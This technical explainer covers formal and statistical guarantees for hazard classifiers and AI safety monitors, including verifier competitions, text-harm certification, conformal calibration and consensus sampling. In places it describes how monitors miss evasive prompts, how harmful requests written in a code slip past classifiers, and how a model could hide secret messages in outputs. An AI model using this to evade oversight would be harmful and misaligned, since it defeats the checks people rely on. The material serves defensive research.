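In practice, the engineer has to estimate the 99% share from a sample. If the original classifier flags all 100 noisy copies in a sample, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above 93.3%, which reduces the certified distance to 1.5σ. Showing that the share is above 99% at the same confidence takes 688 copies, all flagged. Each certificate also covers only the area around one known hazard, so a proof for the whole hazard set would need enough certificates to cover it without gaps.

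### One classifier that reads three sensors

A verifier can also check whether one faulty sensor could make a classifier that combines data from several sensors miss a hazard. The engineer lets the failed sensor's reading take any possible value, keeps the other readings within their normal range for a hazard, and uses the verifier to find the lowest score. If the lowest score stays above the threshold when the engineer repeats this for each sensor, the classifier flags every hazard in the region after any single sensor failure, whatever value the failed sensor reports.

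Suppose a classifier combines three channels, *a*, *b* and *c*, into the score 2*a* + 1.5*b* + *c* − 2 and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. A hazard produces a reading between 0.6 and 1 on every working channel, and a failed channel may report any value between 0 and 1. The score is lowest when each working channel reads 0.6 and the failed one reads 0.

| Failed channel | Lowest score with weights 2, 1.5 and 1 | Lowest score with equal weights |
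|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *b* | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| *a* | −0.5 | 0.1 |

With the original weights, the certificate covers the loss of *c* but not of *a* or *b*. The classifier has a comfortable margin when everything works, but it depends too heavily on *a*. If all three weights are changed to 1.5 and the offset from −2 to −1.7, the lowest score after any single loss is 0.1, so the certificate covers the loss of any one of the three.

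The repair makes false alarms more likely. A channel stuck at 1 adds 1.5 to the score, which leaves it only 0.2 short of an alarm. To avoid a false alarm, the other two channels must each read no more than about 0.067 on harmless inputs. Adjusting the offset could raise this limit to almost 0.1 at most, and unequal weights would lower it.

The limit comes from adding the readings together. A classifier that uses the middle of the three readings does much better. If one channel fails, the middle reading is still at least 0.6 for a hazard, and for a harmless input it is at most the higher of the two working readings. With a threshold of 0.5, harmless readings can reach 0.5 without causing a false alarm. This classifier is equivalent to the two-alarm rule, and a small ReLU network can compute the middle reading exactly.

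But the better design may be harder to verify. If the network calculates the middle reading as the sum of the readings minus the largest and the smallest, interval bounds give a lowest value of −0.8 when one channel fails, although the true lowest value is 0.6. The verifier would need a more precise method to prove that the design works.

A real camera has many pixels, and letting them all vary freely makes the bounds very loose. Some strange image may also actually suppress the alarm. An engineer can avoid both problems by giving each sensor its own network, limiting each network's output to between 0 and 1, and combining only the outputs. The broken camera's channel then stays in that range whatever the camera shows, so the calculation for three channels applies. The engineer still has to certify that each working network outputs at least 0.6 for every hazard.

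### Published defences for multi-sensor classifiers

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a classifier can cope with one bad sensor. Kim and Ghosh (2019) show this in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, using a linear model whose two sensors share some information. The model predicts perfectly on clean data whether it takes the shared information from one sensor, the other, or any mix of both.

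When one sensor becomes noisy, the error depends on how the model divides its reliance on shared information between the sensors. Suppose the shared information has ten times the weight of the information unique to each sensor. If the model takes nine-tenths of the shared information from the camera, camera noise causes about three times the mean squared error that it would with an even split. Kim and Ghosh therefore train the model on whichever corrupted source causes the most error. In a car's object detector, this training improved robustness to noise in one sensor without reducing performance on clean data, but it does not certify that robustness.

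Splitting the input data among several models can provide such a proof. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) train small models on separate sets of features (individual input values) and combine their predictions by vote. Each corrupted feature can change only one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The result therefore stays the same as long as the number of corrupted features is no more than half the lead. If three models all agree, one failure cannot change the result. This matches the earlier requirement of three detectors per hazard when one may fail arbitrarily.

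Their certificate also holds if the faulty feature was wrong throughout the training data, as might happen with a badly calibrated sensor. On small photographs, the median certificate covered 13 corrupted pixels, compared with 10 for the best previous method. On weather data, it covered four features instead of one.

A broken camera corrupts all 1,024 pixels of such a photograph, so 13 is far too few. To certify the classifier against the loss of a whole sensor, the engineer would have to give all of that sensor's data to the same small model. None of the models could then learn to recognise a hazard that shows up only when data from several sensors is combined.

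*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adapts randomised smoothing to classifiers that read two kinds of data. In one test, a model identified emotions from recordings with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. The modified classifier drew 100 random samples of five video frames and 1,000 audio frames from each recording and chose the most common answer. Its certified accuracy was above 40% when up to eight frames of each kind could be false, but fell to zero with ten of each. An older smoothing method certified nothing with eight of each.

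The drop follows from the method's formula. With eight false frames of each kind, about 39% of the samples contain at least one false frame. In the worst case, all of these samples switch from the right answer to the same wrong one, so the right answer needs a lead of about 78 percentage points. With ten false frames of each kind, it needs a lead of about 93 points, but at the confidence level that Wang and colleagues chose, 100 samples can establish a lead of at most about 85 points, even if they all agree.

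More samples would help, but no number is enough if 14 of the 108 video frames are false, because more than half of the samples then contain a false frame. The method therefore can't certify the classifier against complete loss of the camera. It works better with missing data than with false data, since certified accuracy stayed above 60% when an attacker could delete ten frames of each kind.

*COMMIT* (2024) uses smoothing to certify systems that combine a camera with lidar against physical changes such as rotation. For rotation, it reports a 53% improvement in certified robustness over models with a single type of sensor. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on how much the input to a two-sensor classifier must change to alter its answer. The bound is larger when each sensor's input, taken alone, supports the correct answer by a wider margin.

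*CLARGA* (2025) addresses the loss of a whole sensor, which the system replaces with a fixed placeholder. The paper bounds the resulting change in the output by *KL*β‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is the size of the lost sensor's input and β is the sensor's weight in the combination. *K* and *L* limit how much the final classifier and the sensor's own network can amplify a change. If a hazard's score exceeds the threshold by more than this bound, the classifier will still flag it after the sensor fails.

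However, the proof assumes that the network's attention weights, which control how the sensors influence one another, stay the same after a sensor fails. In an ordinary attention network, these weights change with the input. The placeholder also helps only if the system detects the failure, so the result does not cover a sensor that keeps sending plausible but false data.

### When a certificate is false

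Some tools in the 2026 competition report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox tests a large sample of inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, but this can miss a violation. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. Two other tools include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

Tools that aim for real proofs can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They count none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. These counts may be too low, because the organisers generally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. To catch such errors, some problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool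 to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes another kind of error. A calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,001 to 1,000. If it subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1. Computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

Verifiers prove properties of a network that uses exact arithmetic, but the installed network uses rounded arithmetic, as Szász and colleagues point out. Doing the proof more precisely does not remove this difference. To show how large it can be, they altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did its arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another changed just as drastically when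 the computer processed one image at a time instead of ten.

They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and each one missed at least two of the five altered networks. The verifiers included β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, whose techniques the 2026 winner also uses.

Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, so the results do not show that ordinary networks fail this way. In the three-channel example, rounding might change the score in the seventh decimal place, which is negligible beside a margin of 0.1. If a network comes from a trusted source, an engineer can require the lowest score to exceed the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error. However, an untrusted source may have chosen the network's numbers to make that error enormous.

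Rounding also affects the competition when a score is very close to the threshold. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region, but they accept an output that misses the condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claims to have proved the property. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem without either losing points.

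*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates for networks that run with rounded arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest that a sound verifier will probably need the deployed system to perform every operation in a fixed order, so that the proof can follow the same order and rounding rules. The certificate would then apply only to that setup, so a new graphics card or software library could require a new proof. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the decimal point, is a possible alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit.

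## Defining harm precisely enough to verify a text classifier

A verifier needs the hazard set defined as a region, using numbers or formulas. For images, an engineer can start with a photograph of a pedestrian and include every version whose colour values each differ from the original by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every picture in that region still shows the pedestrian, so the classifier should flag them all. Harmful text has no comparable region, so researchers have to build one from examples or rules.

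### Why small changes do not work for text

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Replacing the first word of "Never mix bleach with ammonia" with "Always" turns a safety warning into dangerous advice. Yet two requests for the same poison recipe may have no words in common. A region containing every text that differs from a harmful one by a word or two would therefore include harmless texts and leave out most paraphrases.

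Checking every possible text is also impossible in practice, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a proof about all texts in a set is feasible only if the set has a symbolic description, such as a pattern or a logical rule. The set of texts that contain a 16-digit number has such a description, but the set of texts that would help a poisoner does not.

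Researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a verifier can use distances and regions. But two texts can also have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even if only one is harmful.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, show how much this matters. Their filter compares a prompt's embedding with stored groups of safe and unsafe examples. They report its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The filter reached 0.987 on HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, but only 0.625 on XSTest, where harmless prompts contain alarming words. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which replaced some untraceable results in the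 first.)

### Boxes around paraphrases

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for preparing text so that existing verifiers can handle it. The text problems in the annual verification competition follow the same approach. For each sentence, the designers generated variants by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite the sentence. They computed the variants' embeddings and found the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. According to Ladner and colleagues, the problem set contains 1,080 such boxes, and verifiers have 20 seconds for each. The sentences come from two collections, one about whether a chatbot is human and the other about medical queries.

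A larger box covers more unseen sentences but is more likely to contain a point that the classifier gets wrong. If the box shrinks to a single example, the certificate only repeats the result of testing that example. In *NLP Verification* (2024), the best verified boxes contained up to 47.67% of newly generated sentences, although they filled only a tiny fraction of the embedding space. Another kind of box contained more of these sentences, but the verifier could not certify any boxes of that kind.

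### Enclosing a whole category of harm

Kezins and colleagues wanted a region for a whole category of harm, in their case toxic text. They defined it in the classifier's last hidden layer, which is the list of numbers *x*₁ to *x*_d that the network computes just before its final score. The final step is simple:

score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights *w* and the offset *b* are fixed after training. The function σ turns any number *z* into a score between 0 and 1 that always rises with *z*.

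Suppose a box limits each coordinate *x*ᵢ to the range from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ. The lowest value of *z* in the box is:

*z*_min = *b* + Σᵢ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ)

The formula works because each coordinate contributes separately to the sum. If a coordinate's weight is positive, its contribution is smallest at the lower end of its range. If the weight is negative, the contribution is smallest at the upper end. Taking the smallest contribution from every coordinate gives the box's worst corner, where the sum is smallest. If σ(*z*_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. A box in 768 dimensions has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, but finding the worst one takes a single pass through the coordinates.

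In an invented two-dimensional example, the score is σ(2*x*₁ − *x*₂), the threshold is 0.5, and there are five harmful examples: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1). The classifier flags all five, with the lowest score, 0.73, at (1, 1). The smallest upright box around them lets both coordinates range from 1 to 3. Verification fails on this box because at its worst corner, (1, 3), 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is −1 and the score is only 0.27. But the examples lie along a diagonal, and none of them is near that corner.

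A box tilted so its long side runs along the diagonal fits much better. Its worst corner is (0.9, 1.1), where *z* is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and the score is 0.67, so the classifier flags everything in the box.

Kezins and colleagues tilt their boxes using singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. They rotate the classifier's weights in the same way, so the tilt doesn't change any score. They also try dividing the examples into clusters and drawing a separate box around each cluster.

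### Three classifiers and 10,000 harmful examples

The researchers trained three classifiers themselves, based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two older, smaller language models, BERT and GPT-2. They used AEGIS 2.0, a collection of safe and unsafe exchanges with language models, for training. They defined harm using 10,000 harmful records from a different collection, ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated hate speech.

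Each classifier had two thresholds. The optimal one gave the best balance between catching harm and avoiding false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen records. The pessimistic one was low enough to catch all 100 harmful records. For Llama, both thresholds were 0.80.

Before verifying anything, Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 harmful records and tested how well they captured the remaining 100. For GPT-2, a single box captured 83% of the held-out records, but its precision was only 56%. Many harmless records also lay inside, so a certificate for such a box would guarantee false alarms. For Llama, a single box captured only 23%. Using several boxes raised this to at most 28%, while precision fell from 89% to about 64%.

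Yet the Llama classifier separated harmful from harmless records best, with an AUC of 0.9937, compared with 0.9560 for BERT and 0.8229 for GPT-2. The researchers' explanation is that Llama's representations of harm are too widely dispersed to enclose easily.

The number of dimensions may account for much of this. A new example falls outside the box if even one coordinate is higher or lower than in all 9,900 earlier examples. The chance of that is 2 in 9,901 for any one coordinate. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and if they were independent, a new example would have only about a 44% chance of landing inside, even if it came from the same distribution. With 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, the chance would be 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured.

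### What the counterexamples show

Kezins and colleagues verified the classifiers against boxes built from all 10,000 records and found a counterexample in every configuration, whether they used one box or several and whichever threshold they chose. They conclude that none of the three classifiers offers a strict guarantee over the harmful region.

No certificate was possible for the single boxes, because a box that encloses all the records must contain the harmful ones that the classifier missed. The lowest score on a harmful record was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the pessimistic thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. The researchers reasonably cite these low scores as evidence that the counterexamples reflect real errors, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 records would have found the same errors and also identified the texts.

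The result for several boxes is harder to interpret. The clustering method can leave unusual records outside every cluster, and these may include the low-scoring ones. A box could then fail because the classifier misses a real record inside it, or only because the box has a corner that contains no records.

Empty corners are a serious problem in high dimensions. Suppose each of 768 independent coordinates adds to *z* a value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The total then has a standard deviation of 16, so it almost always lies between −50 and 50, but at the worst corner it is −768. No realistic collection of examples would come near that corner, but the certificate has to cover it because the box contains it.

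A given corner may also have numbers that no text produces. Kezins and colleagues consider it impossible in principle to convert a counterexample back into a prompt, because the last hidden layer compresses the whole text into one list of numbers. Points that no text produces matter only when a box fails verification, since a certificate covers every real text in the box.

A researcher could get certificates by removing the low-scoring records and drawing a tiny box around each of the others. The classifiers would pass, but the hazard set would leave out the harmful texts that they miss.

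### Probabilities under a fitted model

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the harmful records as one or more bell-shaped clouds of points. A mixture avoids the empty corners because it gives very little weight to points far from the examples. The result is the probability that a random point from the mixture scores above the threshold.

Since *z* is a weighted sum of the coordinates, each cloud produces an ordinary bell curve for *z*. If the curve has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share above a threshold τ is:

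1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − *m*)/*s*)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the logarithm converts the threshold from a score into a value of *z*. With several clouds, the answer is the average of their shares, weighted by cloud size.

The table compares these probabilities with the classifiers' results on the 200 test records.

| Classifier and threshold | Modelled harm above threshold | Harmful test records flagged | Harmless test records flagged |
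|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama, 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

BERT reaches 100% at the lower threshold, but the classifier then flags 59 of the 100 harmless records, and its overall accuracy drops from 90% to 70.5%. The 100% is also rounded. One of the harmful records used to fit the model scores 0.070, so the classifier misses it even at this threshold.

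Kezins and colleagues interpret BERT's jump from 55% to 100% as a sign that its guarantees are volatile. The formula shows why the share jumps. They fitted a single cloud for BERT, and a share of 55% means the centre of the bell curve is only about an eighth of a standard deviation above the threshold, so moving the threshold even slightly changes the share considerably.

The modelled probabilities also fit the test results poorly. If only 80% of harmful records scored above 0.80 on the Llama classifier, the chance that all 100 in a random sample would do so is about one in 5 billion. BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful records, but the model predicted 55. Either the test records differ from the 10,000, or the fitted curves are wrong. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between coordinates, because there are more than eight million and 10,000 records are too few to estimate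 them. Counting how many of the 10,000 records score above each threshold would be a simple check on the model.

Like other miss rates, these figures do not apply to an attacker who searches for prompts that get through.

### When the classifier helps to define the hazard

Kezins and colleagues verify only the final layer. This limits the result more than it may seem, because the earlier layers determine which texts count as harmful in the proof.

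If an attacker writes a harmful request in a code that the network fails to decode, the network may represent it much like harmless nonsense, outside every certified box. The classifier then lets the request through, but the certificate is still true because it covers only the inside of the boxes. Harmful texts that the network recognises poorly are therefore more likely to fall outside the proof.

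Verifying the whole network would close this gap only if the hazard set were defined before the text entered the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks that run from the embeddings to the output for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and for a much smaller version of BERT. Each check covers only tiny changes around one input. The method also relies on a safety multiplier. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 removed the false certificates that the researchers found by sampling, but cut the main success rate for changes of up to 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

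*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adapts randomised smoothing to jailbreaks, but somebody still has to decide which prompts are harmful.

### Harms missing from the examples

A proof based on examples covers only the kinds of harm that the examples contain. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their 10,000 records concern toxicity, so self-harm, privacy violations and weapons of mass destruction would receive no certificate. A classifier could pass all their tests and still fail to flag text that helps someone build a bomb.

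Written categories can leave the same kind of gap. Li and colleagues tested ShieldGemma, a guardrail classifier from Google whose published categories include hate, harassment and dangerous content. On HarmBench, which also contains requests involving copyright, phishing and psychological manipulation, its AUC was 0.34, so harmful prompts tended to get lower harm scores than harmless ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to harms missing from ShieldGemma's categories.

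Some kinds of harm are also easier to enclose in a region than others. Li and colleagues' filter reached an AUC of 0.960 for sexual content but only 0.798 for illegal acts, a category that combines five quite different kinds of request. A single region covering all five would probably have to be large and include many harmless texts.

The labels on the examples also become part of the definition of harm. One ToxiGen record that got past the classifiers consists of a prompt full of sexist remarks and a reply about news articles from the Philadelphia area. Letting it through is a miss if the classifier is meant to judge the whole exchange, but may be correct if it is meant to stop harmful replies. The proof treats the record as harmful in both cases.

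A classifier's measured quality can change a lot with the dataset. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 score, which combines the share of harm caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99% on one dataset of harmful prompts, 83% on another and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. Some datasets may be harder than others, which would explain part of the difference, but a score on one dataset does not measure how well a classifier detects harm in general.

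Nobody appears to have published a reply to Kezins and colleagues yet, or to have repeated their analysis on a commercial guardrail classifier.

### Rules for actions instead of text

Much of the recent formal work on guardrails avoids the problem by checking what an AI agent does instead of what it writes. An agent acts through tools, for instance by changing an order or issuing a refund. A refund has an amount, a customer and an order number, so a company can state exactly when to allow it.

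*LEANGUARD* (2026) allows each proposed action only if it satisfies rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The decision can depend on earlier actions, on what the user has seen and on whether someone has given authorisation. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before the agent uses any tool, then monitors the agent while it works. In the reported tests, agents using Soteria never violated the specification and completed more tasks than agents using the best alternative.

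These guarantees are much stronger than any available for harmful text, but they depend on someone turning a written policy into formal rules. *Soteria* uses a language model for part of this work and people to check the result. It also assumes that the tools behave as described. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one language model draft the rules and another criticise them. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

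A system can also depend on a language model to apply its rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into verified checks on tool use, describes an earlier system, VeriGuard, that verifies its rules in advance but uses a language model to match the agent's data to them. If a rule permits refunds only for damaged goods, a model may then have to decide whether a customer's complaint describes damage, and the verification does not cover that decision.

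A specification can omit a necessary rule. Suppose a shop's policy limits each refund to $100 but doesn't limit how many refunds a customer may receive. An agent could pay one customer $10,000 in a hundred refunds without violating the policy.

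## Statistical guarantees and guarantees that rest on a trusted subset

Researchers also call some results provable even though they do not cover every hazard. Some bound the share of hazards a detector misses. Others hold only if enough models in a group are sound, and one of these requires no definition of harm.

### A test without a miss

Suppose a detector flags all 3,000 hazards in a test. If its miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1% and lower when *p* is higher. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. This calculation requires the test hazards to be independent random draws from those the detector will face in use. Frames from one video of a pedestrian are not independent, so testing on 3,000 of them would not justify the same confidence.

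A miss rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 misses in a million hazards, and they may all be of the same kind. If pedestrians in thick fog make up 0.1% of hazards, a detector that misses every one of them still has about a 5% chance of passing the test.

To support a claim about single failures, engineers would also have to repeat the test with each sensor disconnected in turn. With three sensors, they would need about 4,100 hazards to be 95% confident of all three results at once, although they could use the same recordings for all three runs.

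### Choosing a threshold by conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the engineer chooses an acceptable miss rate, such as 10%, and calculates a threshold that meets it on average.

1. Collect 19 hazards that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them and sort the scores. Suppose the lowest three are 0.31, 0.44 and 0.52.
3. Set the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.44, and flag every input that scores at least that much.

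A new hazard from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

With *n* calibration hazards and an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. If *k* is zero, there are too few hazards to set a threshold, and the engineer can only flag everything. An acceptable miss rate of 0.5% requires at least 199 hazards.

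The method works for any classifier, but it requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration hazards and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption can fail if the weather changes or if an attacker chooses prompts because they get low scores.

The 10% is also an average over the sets of 19 hazards that the engineer might have collected. About 42% of those sets give a threshold that misses more than 10% of hazards, and about 8% give one that misses more than 20%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 10%, the engineer can collect 29 hazards and set the threshold at their lowest score.

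In statistics, a method's coverage is the share of new cases it handles correctly. A detector with 90% coverage may miss every pedestrian in fog, so this kind of coverage has little in common with the double coverage in the theorem.

### A failure detector for a taxiing aircraft

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) used conformal prediction to set the threshold of a failure detector for a simulated light aircraft. A controller steers the aircraft along the runway using images from a wing camera. The detector should flag any image taken from a position where the controller would later steer the aircraft off the runway.

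The researchers trained the detector on images from three runways in the morning and at night. They calibrated it to catch 99.5% of dangerous images on average, then tested it in the evening on the same runways and two new ones. It caught 99.2% on average, compared with 98.0% at an ordinary threshold of 0.5.

Some individual results were worse. On one new runway in clear weather, the detector caught 98.1% of dangerous images, missing almost four times as many as the target allowed. Chakraborty and colleagues report at least 99.5% for the three familiar runways, but their table shows lower figures in three of the six tests there, the lowest being 98.3%. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the evening images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. When the researchers recalibrated the detector with images from the test conditions, the average rose to 99.5%.

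The higher detection rate came with more false alarms. The share of images classified correctly fell from 94.3% to 89.8% after the first calibration and to 87.3% after the second. The misses were also systematic. For example, the detector did poorly on yellow runway lines because no training runway had them.

All these percentages depend on labels from another neural network, which estimated where the aircraft would leave the runway. An alarm helps only if the response to it works. In one version, the aircraft slowed down whenever the detector flagged an image. The researchers estimated that this cut the share of starting conditions that led the aircraft off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%.

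### A limit on false alarms for language models

Conformal risk control applies the same reasoning to other kinds of error, such as false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a monitor that can interrupt a language model while it writes. A second model repeatedly scores how safe the text is so far, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold.

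To calibrate the monitor, the researchers run it on *n* outputs that they know to be safe. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

(*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

Here *m* is the number of safe outputs that the monitor would wrongly stop, and ε is the acceptable rate of false alarms. The 1 is added in case the next safe output also causes a false alarm. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 20%, the monitor may wrongly stop at most 19 of them.

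This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the monitor, gives detection rates at the 20% limit. The monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset, where its scoring model had been trained on similar material. In a set of conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, it caught 32%, while a more complex monitor caught 54%. A monitor that stopped one conversation in five at random would also meet the limit, and it would catch 20% of the harmful ones.

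Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that limits missed hazards. It still needs labelled calibration data from the same distribution as the outputs in use, and the quality of its scores limits how well the monitor can work.

A system can also release only those outputs whose reliability score is high enough. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) bounds the average error among the released outputs at a stated confidence level. Its standard formula works for any error measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong entries in a form, but this generality requires more data. To show with 95% confidence that the average error is at most 5%, the formula requires 738 released outputs, even if all of them are perfect. If each output is either right or wrong, a zero-failure calculation requires only 59, all of which must be right.

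### Outputs that several models would produce

A language model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program. Some hidden content is provably undetectable from the output alone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing how likely several models are to produce the same output. A model that hides a message is far more likely than the others to produce the picture that contains it.

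Their method, consensus sampling, uses *k* models, at least *s* of which should be safe. It runs for up to *R* rounds, each with three steps:

1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would produce that output.
3. Release the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.

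If no round releases an output, the system abstains, which means that the user gets no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. A harmless output has probabilities of 10%, 8% and 12% under the three models. The two lowest average 9% and all three average 10%, so the system releases this output 90% of the time it comes up. A harmful output has a probability of 0.1% under each safe model and 50% under the third, so the system releases it only about 0.6% of the time it comes up.

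In any round, the chance of drawing a particular output is the average of the probabilities that the *k* models assign to it. Multiplying this by the release probability gives the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average for the safe models. Over *R* rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. This holds for every prompt and every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define harm or know which models are safe.

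The bound is useful only if the safe models are very unlikely to cause the harm in question. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) guesses that a jailbreak may have a 5% chance of succeeding against today's models, which would make the bound for ten rounds 50%. If a safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of hiding a particular message, the bound for ten rounds is one in 100 million.

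More rounds make an answer more likely but weaken the bound. If the two safe models in a group of three have an overlap of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities for every output, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. Getting this below 5% takes 29 rounds, and the bound then allows 29 times the safe models' risk. Abstaining is more likely with long texts, because two safe models may word them so differently that their probabilities hardly overlap.

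Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling released no such pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%. The two safe sources were the same image model, so their overlap was perfect.

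With three models and *s* = 2, the method tolerates one arbitrarily bad model, much as the coverage theorem allows for one failed detector. The bound gives little protection if the supposedly safe models share a weakness, and some jailbreaks work on many models. The bound also applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk can build up over repeated use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes this control over risk as partial and proposes a variant that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

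### Proving from disagreement that a classifier is faulty

Engineers often have no labels for the inputs a classifier receives in use, so they can't calculate its miss rate. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) shows that, even without labels, the answers from a group of classifiers can prove that at least one of them falls below a required standard.

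In their example, language models graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 as wrong and 47 as right. The standard requires each grader to recognise more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Let *W* be the unknown number of answers that are actually wrong.

- Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong. For these to include more than half of the *W* wrong answers, *W* must be less than 54.
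- GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as right. For these to include more than half of the 281 − *W* right answers, *W* must be more than 187.

No number meets both conditions, so at least one grader fails the standard. The proof holds even if the graders' mistakes are correlated, and it can't produce a false alarm if the problems have correct answers. It doesn't show which grader failed, but here the answer key shows that both did. Mistral Large caught 26 of 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 21 of 44 right ones.

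Claude Haiku, a third model used as a grader, met the standard. Comparing only Claude Haiku and Mistral Large would not have raised the alarm, because both would meet the standard if between 12 and 53 of the answers were wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm also does not go off when all the classifiers fail in the same way.

An alarm that compares only the outputs of safety classifiers can miss a complete failure to detect rare hazards. Suppose two classifiers must each be right on at least 99% of hazards and 99% of harmless inputs. If both meet this standard, the shares of inputs they flag can differ by at most one percentage point. In a stream of 10,000 inputs, a difference of more than 100 flags therefore proves that at least one classifier falls short. But suppose the stream contains ten hazards, and one classifier flags exactly those ten while the other has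 failed and flags nothing. The alarm does not go off, because both classifiers would meet the standard if the stream contained no hazards.

The alarm also assumes that a correct answer exists for every input. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that the test itself may be faulty. Two classifiers of harmful text, for example, might disagree because nobody has settled what counts as harm.

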